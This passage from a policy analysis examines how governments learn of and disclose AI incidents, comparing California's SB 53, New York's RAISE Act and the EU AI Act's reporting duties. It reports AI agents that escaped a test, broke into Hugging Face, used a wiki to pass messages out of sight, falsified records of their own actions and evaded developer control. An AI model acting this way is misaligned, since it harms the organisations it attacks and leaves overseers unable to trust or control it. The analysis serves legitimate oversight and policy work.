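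Speaking is usually cheaper than halting a model, so it takes less evidence to justify. Suppose a public warning costs $20 million and would prevent 2% of the original $40 billion harm, or $800 million. Issuing it is then worthwhile if the experts' warning has more than a 2.5% chance of being true. The same 5% chance as before would justify a statement but not a halt. The calculation leaves out Betts's point that people stop listening after too many false alarms.

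The American swine flu campaign of 1976 was an expensive response to an epidemic that never came. After a soldier at Fort Dix died, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the campaign in December, after reports that some recipients had developed a paralysing nerve disorder. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating the decision to make the vaccine and the decision to use it as one. They could have stockpiled it and waited for a second outbreak. Similarly, a government responding to an AI incident could send inspectors and obtain logs early while holding back an order to halt.

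### When silence is defensible

Security researchers have a well-tested reason for keeping quiet about an unfixed flaw. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details become public once users can protect themselves. If many makers' products share the flaw, a coordinator may contact them all. Makers normally face a deadline, because some would otherwise delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero team generally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

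This practice justifies withholding the attack method, as the US government did with the June jailbreak. But a victim needs to know that someone has broken in, and officials can say so without explaining how. The practice is also hard to apply when the flaw is an AI model's tendency to misbehave, because nobody can say when a repair will be ready. A government that promised to speak after the repair might never speak.

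A criminal inquiry is another decent reason for official silence, since publicity can warn a suspect or damage an innocent person's reputation. The US Justice Department normally refuses to confirm or deny an investigation, but it makes exceptions to protect public safety or to reassure a community that someone is investigating. The FBI's "no comment" on Hugging Face followed ordinary practice, but it gave the White House no reason to be vague about its own plans, especially when OpenAI had already admitted that its agents were responsible.

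Protecting secret sources rarely requires complete silence, because officials can often publish a conclusion without revealing how they reached it. The United States did this in the winter of 2021–22, when it warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. If only one person could have known the conclusion, publishing it would give the source away, but the government can still brief the affected company or a legislative committee.

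Officials will most often excuse their silence by saying that the facts are incomplete, which is a good reason for a day or two. After that they can say what they know, what they don't know and when they will speak again. Reassuring the public before the facts are known is a worse mistake than silence. British ministers said for years that beef was safe to eat despite mad cow disease, until in March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably passed to humans. Lord Phillips's public inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but had believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry still called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that the public felt betrayed.

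### Whether people panic

The fear of panic is much less well founded than officials tend to assume. Enrico Quarantelli, one of the founders of disaster sociology, argued in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) that people flee in panic mainly when they believe their escape routes are closing. Later research on fires, floods and earthquakes found that such flight is rare. People look for their families, help strangers, or don't take the warning seriously enough. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, in *Elites and Panic* (2008), suggest that officials who fear a panicking public may themselves overreact, for instance by withholding information that people need.

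People can still respond more strongly than a government wants. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 144,000 people left the area. They had heard contradictory statements for days and left out of caution, not panic, so governments should probably speak more clearly.

Bank runs are a better argument for care, because it can be rational to withdraw your money if you expect others to withdraw theirs. A government that learned of an AI agent inside a bank's systems might sensibly secure the bank before announcing anything. Most AI incidents, however, carry no risk of a run. The public is also already familiar with the general idea that AI could be dangerous. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about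 a potential threat to human survival.

### The Soviet silence after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government could have offered several of these excuses, since the facts were incomplete, the nuclear industry was secretive and officials feared panic. It is a hard case because the government did act, but told only the people involved. It sent crews to fight the fire, set up a commission, and evacuated Pripyat, the town of nearly 50,000 people beside the plant, on the afternoon of 27 April.

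On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Swedish officials began asking Moscow questions. That evening Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long. Kyiv held its May Day parade as usual. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first addressed the country about the Chernobyl accident on 14 May.

The Soviet government's silence about Chernobyl added to the harm from the accident. Radioactive iodine gets into milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children, and half of it decays every eight days. Families who knew this could have avoided fresh milk for the few weeks that mattered most. The UN's scientific committee on radiation later counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or adolescents, and attributed a large share to the iodine. Polish officials could do nothing about the reactor,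 but information from their own instruments and foreign news was enough for them to protect people. They began handing out protective iodine on 29 April and reached more than 10 million children.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. If a radioactive release may cross a border and matter for another country's safety, the state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the accident's nature, time and exact location, then send further information as it becomes available. The required details include the "assumed or established" cause, so a government can't wait to notify others until its investigation is over.

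The Convention has weaknesses. The state itself judges whether the release matters, must give notice "forthwith" but with no deadline in hours, and faces no penalty for silence. The Convention also requires the state to tell other governments, which may or may not tell their citizens.

AI incidents may be easier to hide than nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union kept the Chernobyl explosion secret for less than three days because the wind carried radioactive material to Sweden. Australia's Medicare agency learned of its intruder only when OpenAI wrote to it, nearly three months later. The Soviet government also knew about the explosion almost at once because it ran the reactor, whereas a government today may be silent only because a private company has not told it about an incident. A treaty between governments would not solve that problem unless each government also required its companies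 to report.

### Waiting for a crisis

A single government can act before a disaster, as the Commerce Department did in June, whether or not that was wise. The speed of the 1986 Convention seems to support the view that governments act only after one. But Chatham House predicts only that durable governance of AI "may" have to wait for a crisis, and its prediction is limited to international agreements.

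The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985, the year before the Chernobyl explosion. The explosion made reporting rules urgent, but the negotiators already had those guidelines to start from. A government that expects to act only after a crisis still has good reason to draft its rules now.

A crisis may also fail to bring governments to agreement. Chatham House notes that companies still control most technical evaluations of their models, and that countries can't reach agreement without a shared view of what counts as credible evidence. After an AI disaster, one government might blame the model and another a hacker, and the records that could show the cause might belong to the company.

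Some campaigners say that the main obstacle is a lack of political will, since companies and governments leave many known precautions unused. Public opinion doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found 86% support for independent safety standards. But people can support a policy in a poll without basing their vote on it. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* argues instead that the main difficulty is getting people to understand the threat, and quotes American politicians of both parties who already take it seriously.

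In the summer of 2026 the United States was short of inspectors, legal powers and penalties, and political will could produce all three. A lack of will explains less about how the incidents themselves went wrong, because OpenAI's staff misjudged their own alerts, and Australia's government was willing to respond but found out late.

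## What reporting laws require and what they miss

Governments can learn of incidents sooner by requiring developers to report them. California and the European Union already do this, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. The United States has no general federal equivalent. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, concluded in late November that no breakout by then had clearly met the states' reporting threshold, and lawyers still disagree about whether EU law covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

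### California

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

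1. Stolen or altered weights: someone gets at a frontier model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does damage.
3. Loss of control: the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

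"Catastrophic risk" has its own definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. (A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage.)

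The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 15-day report can be very short, because it needs only the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

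The public can't obtain these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office will produce an annual summary without company names for the legislature and the governor. The Office or the attorney general may pass individual reports to the governor or the federal government, but neither has to. A company could therefore report an incident to the state as the law requires, and the president might not hear about it.

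A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for them.

The state may also struggle to detect when a company has failed to report an incident. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

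SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. The concern must be about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team who learned the same facts would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

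Large developers must also send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before anything goes wrong, provided the company has looked for it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its provisions, described in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), set the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically.

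New York allows 72 hours instead of 15 days, but the bigger difference may be when the clock starts. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York it starts when the developer either determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company there can't postpone the deadline by keeping its investigation open, as OpenAI did for at least 29 days before it told Australia about the Medicare portal. (That incident probably wouldn't have met the New York definition anyway, since nobody was injured by it and the damage was far below $1 billion.)

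The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Reports go to a new state office called DIGIT, which opened an online portal on 10 November so that large developers could register before the law takes effect. The reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, and the first annual summary isn't due until 2028. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the Act gives them no right to sue.

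Illinois's SB 315 also has a 72-hour deadline and takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict how officials can share companies' assessments of internal use. They worry that important information could be "locked away in a state agency in Illinois" when federal officials would be the ones able to act on it.

### The EU's two duties

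The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both depend on the term "serious incident". As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, the definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
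- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" means that an incident can count even when the software leads to harm only through a person's decision. For example, hospital software might wrongly mark a patient as low priority, and a doctor then sends the patient home, where the patient dies.

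Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

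Because "undue delay" is vague, the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed all of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the deadlines as five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

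Article 73 covers high-risk systems. Developers must report incidents to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident happened. They must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 if somebody has died, and within two in the most severe or widespread cases. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the draft guidance on these duties that the Commission published in September 2025.

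The table compares the main duties. Illinois has no row of its own because its definition and its 72-hour deadline match New York's.

| Law | Reports go to | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum fine | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only | None; annual summary from 2027 |
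| New York, RAISE Act | DIGIT | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | None; annual summary from 2028 |
| EU, Article 55 | AI Office | Serious incident, general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 5 or 15 days under the Code for the cases above | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Confidential |
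| EU, Article 73 | National authority | Serious incident, high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the worst cases | Set by national law | Confidential |

The fines differ far more than the deadlines. If a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion failed to report an incident, the EU could fine it up to €600 million, while California could fine it up to $1 million for a first failure.

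### The Hugging Face break-in under the state definition

SB 53 was already law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but they share SB 53's definition, so the same test applies to all three.

Start with stolen weights. The agents took credentials and private code, and the intrusion injured nobody, so this category fails whatever the code contained.

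The incident partly meets the statute's definition of catastrophic harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, so their behaviour matches two of the three kinds the statute lists. But the incident caused no deaths or injuries, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, which is far below the $1 billion threshold.

For the same reason, the incident does not qualify as a loss of control under the law. One can reasonably say that OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the law also requires death or bodily injury.

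That leaves deception, which has several elements, and the incident has to satisfy all of them.

The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena considered this element arguable in July, when public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for it looks stronger now that METR has found agents falsifying small parts of the record of their own actions, a record their developer relies on as evidence.

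The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This requirement is probably met, because although ExploitGym was an evaluation, nobody designed it to make agents attack a real company or tamper with their logs.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its possible misbehaviour more dangerous, and the theft of some code is far from an event that kills 50 people. One could answer that hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their tasks, which is surely relevant to the chance of a worse attack. But the statute doesn't define how large an increase is material or the baseline for measuring it, and the company is the first to judge whether the requirement is met.

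California officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. That seems a defensible reading of the law but a poor result for a state that wanted early warning.

OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, so California's deadline for a report would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company had told the public. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. If OpenAI's staff had recognised a critical safety incident when they traced suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, a New York report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. But on-call staff thought the test could continue, so it is hard to say that they had the reasonable belief that starts the 72-hour period.

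The report would also have contained little detail. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know to judge the danger, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether similar incidents had happened before. California requires only a short report, which wouldn't have to include any of this.

### The break-in under EU law

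OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about Hugging Face. Whether it had to is disputed, on two separate grounds.

One reason the EU's reporting rules may not apply is that the break-in happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, therefore thinks the break-in probably falls outside the rules, even though he calls it the most consequential AI security incident to date. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

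The Commission disagrees. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is about right on the exemption's purpose, which is to leave laboratories alone because what happens there mostly stays there. The Act's wording is the difficulty. Scannell argues that it applies when a company chooses to offer a model or put it into service, and a company doesn't choose an escape. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In June OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and if it was on the EU market by July, the exemption would be harder to claim for that part of the attack.

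The other ground is whether the harm was serious enough. Taking the four kinds in turn:

- Death or serious harm to health: none.
- Critical infrastructure: doubtful. A site for sharing AI models may matter a great deal to programmers, but Hugging Face kept running, and the disruption would have to be irreversible as well as serious.
- Fundamental rights: possible if the agents exposed personal data in breach of EU privacy law, but the known thefts were of code and credentials.
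- Property or the environment: arguable. Hugging Face lost exclusive possession of four private code repositories, though it still has the code. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague.

On this reading, the break-in isn't clearly a serious incident, and Fischer and Presta reach a similar conclusion. They add that the Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. OpenAI signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. That makes the case for reporting much stronger, but if Article 55 doesn't apply to the testing phase, OpenAI had only made a promise about a duty that didn't yet exist.

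Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The dispute has done little harm so far because OpenAI reported the incident anyway, but it will matter more when a company does not want to report.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how hard it is to predict what a company will report. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm, yet OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without "undue delay."

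In the other incident, known as the RubyGems incident, OpenAI filed no formal report, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Both of OpenAI's decisions may have been correct, but a competitor would struggle to learn the rule from them.

### The AI Office's inquiry

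The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Before then, the Office could only ask developers to cooperate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. The Office can demand documents and information, then evaluate a model itself, and then require the developer to correct a problem, which can mean withdrawing the model.

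A developer can be fined for refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information. The rules for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how a developer must give access to its model and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

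On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic over its models' intrusions into three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the Office had judged insufficient. No public account specifies what was missing. The best clue is a statement by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

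OpenAI's public report already covered much of how its agents got out in July. Judging only from the subjects of the questions, the Office may have wanted to know what would stop other agents from getting out, and whether anyone outside the company had checked.

The European Commission also sought advice from its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, the Commission says. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts were concerned that leading developers had inadequate security practices and that many incidents might be going unreported.

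These were requests for information, and the Commission had not found that either company broke the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was still questioning both companies. If either company contests a finding or a fine, a court may have to decide whether the testing exemption covers an agent that has left the test.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the European Commission and EU countries share information with other governments under confidentiality agreements. The US government could therefore learn about an incident at a San Francisco company from officials in Brussels.

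### Australia's proposal

Australia has proposed requiring AI companies to report "rogue" AI incidents as part of new national standards for AI companies and data centres. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) calls the plan's safety arrangements for frontier models a pleasant surprise, because experts had long called for them but the government had barely mentioned them.

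News that the government was consulting on a duty to report rogue AI came out on 18 September. Staff at Services Australia already knew about an incident of that kind, the intrusion into the Medicare portal, but the Prime Minister's office did not yet know.

The proposal was still a consultation draft, so it placed no obligation on OpenAI, and there is no sign that it has since become law. Its value will depend on details such as the definition of "rogue". A narrow definition could exclude the Medicare incident, since the agent apparently saw nobody's medical records.

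### What a threshold of death or large loss leaves out

Apart from Hugging Face and the wiki, the states' definition seems to exclude the incidents involving the Medicare portal, the three organisations that Anthropic's models got into, the three that Google's Gemini entered and the false visa applications. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. Somebody could have been hurt if officers had acted on the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but the company's duty to report would then have depended largely on luck.

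The definition also misses losses that are large only when added together. Suppose 100 incidents each cause $20 million of property damage and injure nobody. The damage totals $2 billion, twice the threshold, but none of the incidents meets the catastrophic-harm test because the law counts the damage from each incident separately.

Near misses mostly fall outside these laws too. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, nobody had been harmed, so only the deception category could have applied, and someone would have had to argue that the agents' behaviour showed an increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is circular. Officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it involved deception or a higher risk, but the company has to decide both before it owes them a report.

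Other American laws don't fill the gap. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) review general laws, such as the rule that listed companies disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors. A company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in a test if that behaviour leads to no data breach, investor loss or consumer harm.

Some dangerous systems fall outside these laws because of how they were built. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, small enough to run locally, powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Such a model may have taken far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its developer would then not have to report anything under the state laws. The developer of an open model also usually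 can't see what it does when people run it on their own machines. Matias and Zhang would have reporting rules consider how autonomous a system is, where people use it and which tools it has, as well as the computing power behind it.

The EU's draft guidance on serious incidents may have a related weakness. A submission to the Commission, described in Tech Policy Press, criticized the draft for focusing on single agents and single failures. If each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did a small part of the damage, asking which malfunction led to the harm may not produce a useful answer.

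Lowering the threshold wouldn't help with incidents that the developer hasn't noticed, such as the takeover of the German wiki, which outside researchers discovered.

### Why legislators might want a high threshold

The simplest argument for a high threshold is that a low one would produce too many reports. OpenAI searched billions of old runs for other victims. Suppose a developer performs a billion runs a year, and in one in a million the model takes a minor uninstructed action, such as opening a website it was supposed to avoid. Under a low threshold, that company would file 1,000 reports a year for these actions alone. A small state office might well overlook the report about Hugging Face among 1,000 minor ones.

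The burden on companies is a stronger argument against broad reporting requirements than the length of a report suggests. Writing the report takes little work, but deciding whether an event qualifies takes engineers' and lawyers' time, probably in the days when the engineers are most needed elsewhere. The findings in SB 53 mention wanting to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A low threshold could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since each discovery would create another duty. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

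The states' definition gives companies legal certainty only where there is a death, an injury or an enormous loss. A company can usually tell whether somebody has died, but it can argue for weeks about whether an agent's action was "significant". For everything else, the company has to interpret "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk", which are no clearer than anything in the EU Act. Legal certainty matters more as fines increase, which is why businesses have complained about vague terms in the EU's definition.

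Brookings, a Washington think tank, presents California's approach as a way to begin with structured transparency and collect evidence for later regulation without halting a valuable technology. That is politically sensible, and a modest law may be the only kind that passes. But incident reports will supply little of that evidence, because they are compulsory mainly after deaths or huge losses. In most years there will be none, and when there is one, the government will probably already know about the incident.

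These arguments are all strongest against reports that are fast, detailed and backed by heavy fines. The state laws require a few lines, keep them confidential and set a maximum penalty that a large developer would barely notice. Arnold and Llerena argue that such a light duty can cover a much wider range of events, and that legislators should save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They seem right at least about the burden, since California's report takes an afternoon to write but has a threshold suited to a very demanding law.

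## What the US federal government asks developers to report

If a US developer finds that its AI model has tried to evade human oversight, the company can usually keep this private without breaking federal law. Merken and Scarcella found in September 2026 that no federal system generally requires companies to disclose dangerous behaviour when they discover it. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Google, for example, took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

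### Older laws that may apply

General data-breach laws apply to AI companies. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal statutes impose similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. But most of the known intrusions by AI agents exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta. Even when an agent takes personal data, the duty to notify people falls mainly on the organisation that held it. For example, if an agent copied a clinic's patient list during a developer's test, the clinic would have to notify its patients, and it might not know that the test had caused the breach.

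The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella's examples are concealing known security weaknesses and making inaccurate claims about safeguards. The FTC can therefore punish a misleading silence once someone discovers it, but this authority doesn't create a routine duty to report.

Criminal law fits even less well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires prosecutors to prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond the access they had. The OpenAI staff who started the July test did not intend to break into Hugging Face, and prosecutors can't charge an agent. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack. That may be slightly too strong, since Merken and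 Scarcella note that the Justice Department could use fraud, securities and cyber statutes and argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. A company that fears prosecution has another reason not to report.

### The White House Accord

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration began to fill the gap without waiting for Congress. Most of its measures have no legal force of their own.

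| Measure | Date | What it involves | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | 29 September | Safety teams, internal controls and outside audits | Nonbinding |
| Disclosure demand | 9 October | Immediate disclosure of incidents, and repair of the harm | "Not optional", but no statute behind it |
| Emil Michael's process | Assigned 15 October | A standard way to tell federal officials about incidents | None until it exists |
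| Ten key practices | 16 October | Preparing for, handling and reporting control incidents | Voluntary |
| Advice on liability | November and December | Leniency for companies that share information | Addressed to agencies; can't bind courts |

The Accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Fischer and Presta describe their commitment as four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December the companies and the chairs of the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on deadlines for four central goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). According to Reuters' story on the auditor deadline, the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by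 31 January 2027.

The auditors will arrive a month before the standards they might check, and none of these dates is a deadline for reporting an incident. An outside auditor could still help a government learn of one, because while reviewing a developer's controls they might question an alert that its own staff had dismissed. But the developer hires the auditor, and unless their contract allows the auditor to report a worrying finding, it may never reach the government.

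### The disclosure demand

The task force's statement of 9 October went further than the Accord. The task force wrote that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, remedy any damage and put safeguards in place. It also told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected organisations and any Americans harmed. Curi and colleagues note that federal policy had until then been voluntary, at least in name.

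The statement does not define an incident, so it is unclear whether an agent that buys eggs without permission counts. It also does not name an office to receive reports from other companies. "Immediately" could mean as soon as the event happens, once somebody notices it, or once the company has worked out what happened. Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September and told the government on 8 October, and the task force did not say whether that was too slow.

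Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand the task force's first "action", and the quotation marks, which are Gold's, seem fair. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority, meaning no act of Congress gives it power over anyone.

Some of the task force's leaders do have powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, a co-chair, chairs the FTC and could open a consumer protection case. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, oversees the intelligence agencies, and co-chair Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office. Neither the intelligence agencies nor the personnel office regulates AI developers. The third co-chair, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

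### The process assigned to Emil Michael

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It adopted a charter, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Hoefer writes that it also put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force had a 120-day time limit, which ends on 12 February 2027 if it runs from that meeting.

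The process does not seem to exist yet. In mid-November Michael was still discussing reporting protocols with the companies, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This news item on a software vendor's website is a weak source, but it is consistent with Fischer and Presta's description of companies making their own choices two weeks later.

Michael's job at the Pentagon gives him access to secure channels and people who understand hacking, but the Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. A company in that position may worry that an honest account of a failed safeguard will be used against it in the dispute. It would help if the finished process specified who can read a report and what they can use it for.

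### An offer of leniency

A month after warning that it would not tolerate delay, the task force was discussing incentives for reporting. According to Emergent, officials at a closed meeting in mid-November advised federal agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents. The officials thought existing standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information.

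Other accounts suggest the offer was meant for somebody else. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes a discussion about getting critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), published in December, covers a memo about encouraging voluntary reports of cyber threats and easing liability for companies.

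Few people would object to protecting a hospital that reports an AI-powered attack, because the hospital is a victim, whereas a developer that reports its own stray agent is the source of the problem. If the memo covers only cyber threats, it may also fail to protect a developer whose model sends a false tip to the police, because no hacking is involved.

In September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had refused to let the government become a liability shield for AI companies, telling them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The later advice doesn't necessarily contradict him, because a federal agency can promise not to fine a company over what it voluntarily reports while leaving victims free to sue. But the promise may do little to reassure a company's lawyers, since a memo to federal agencies can't stop a private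 lawsuit or a state attorney general.

### The ten practices

The federal guidance of 16 October is much more detailed than the task force's demand. NIST, NSA and CISA divide their ten practices into five stages.

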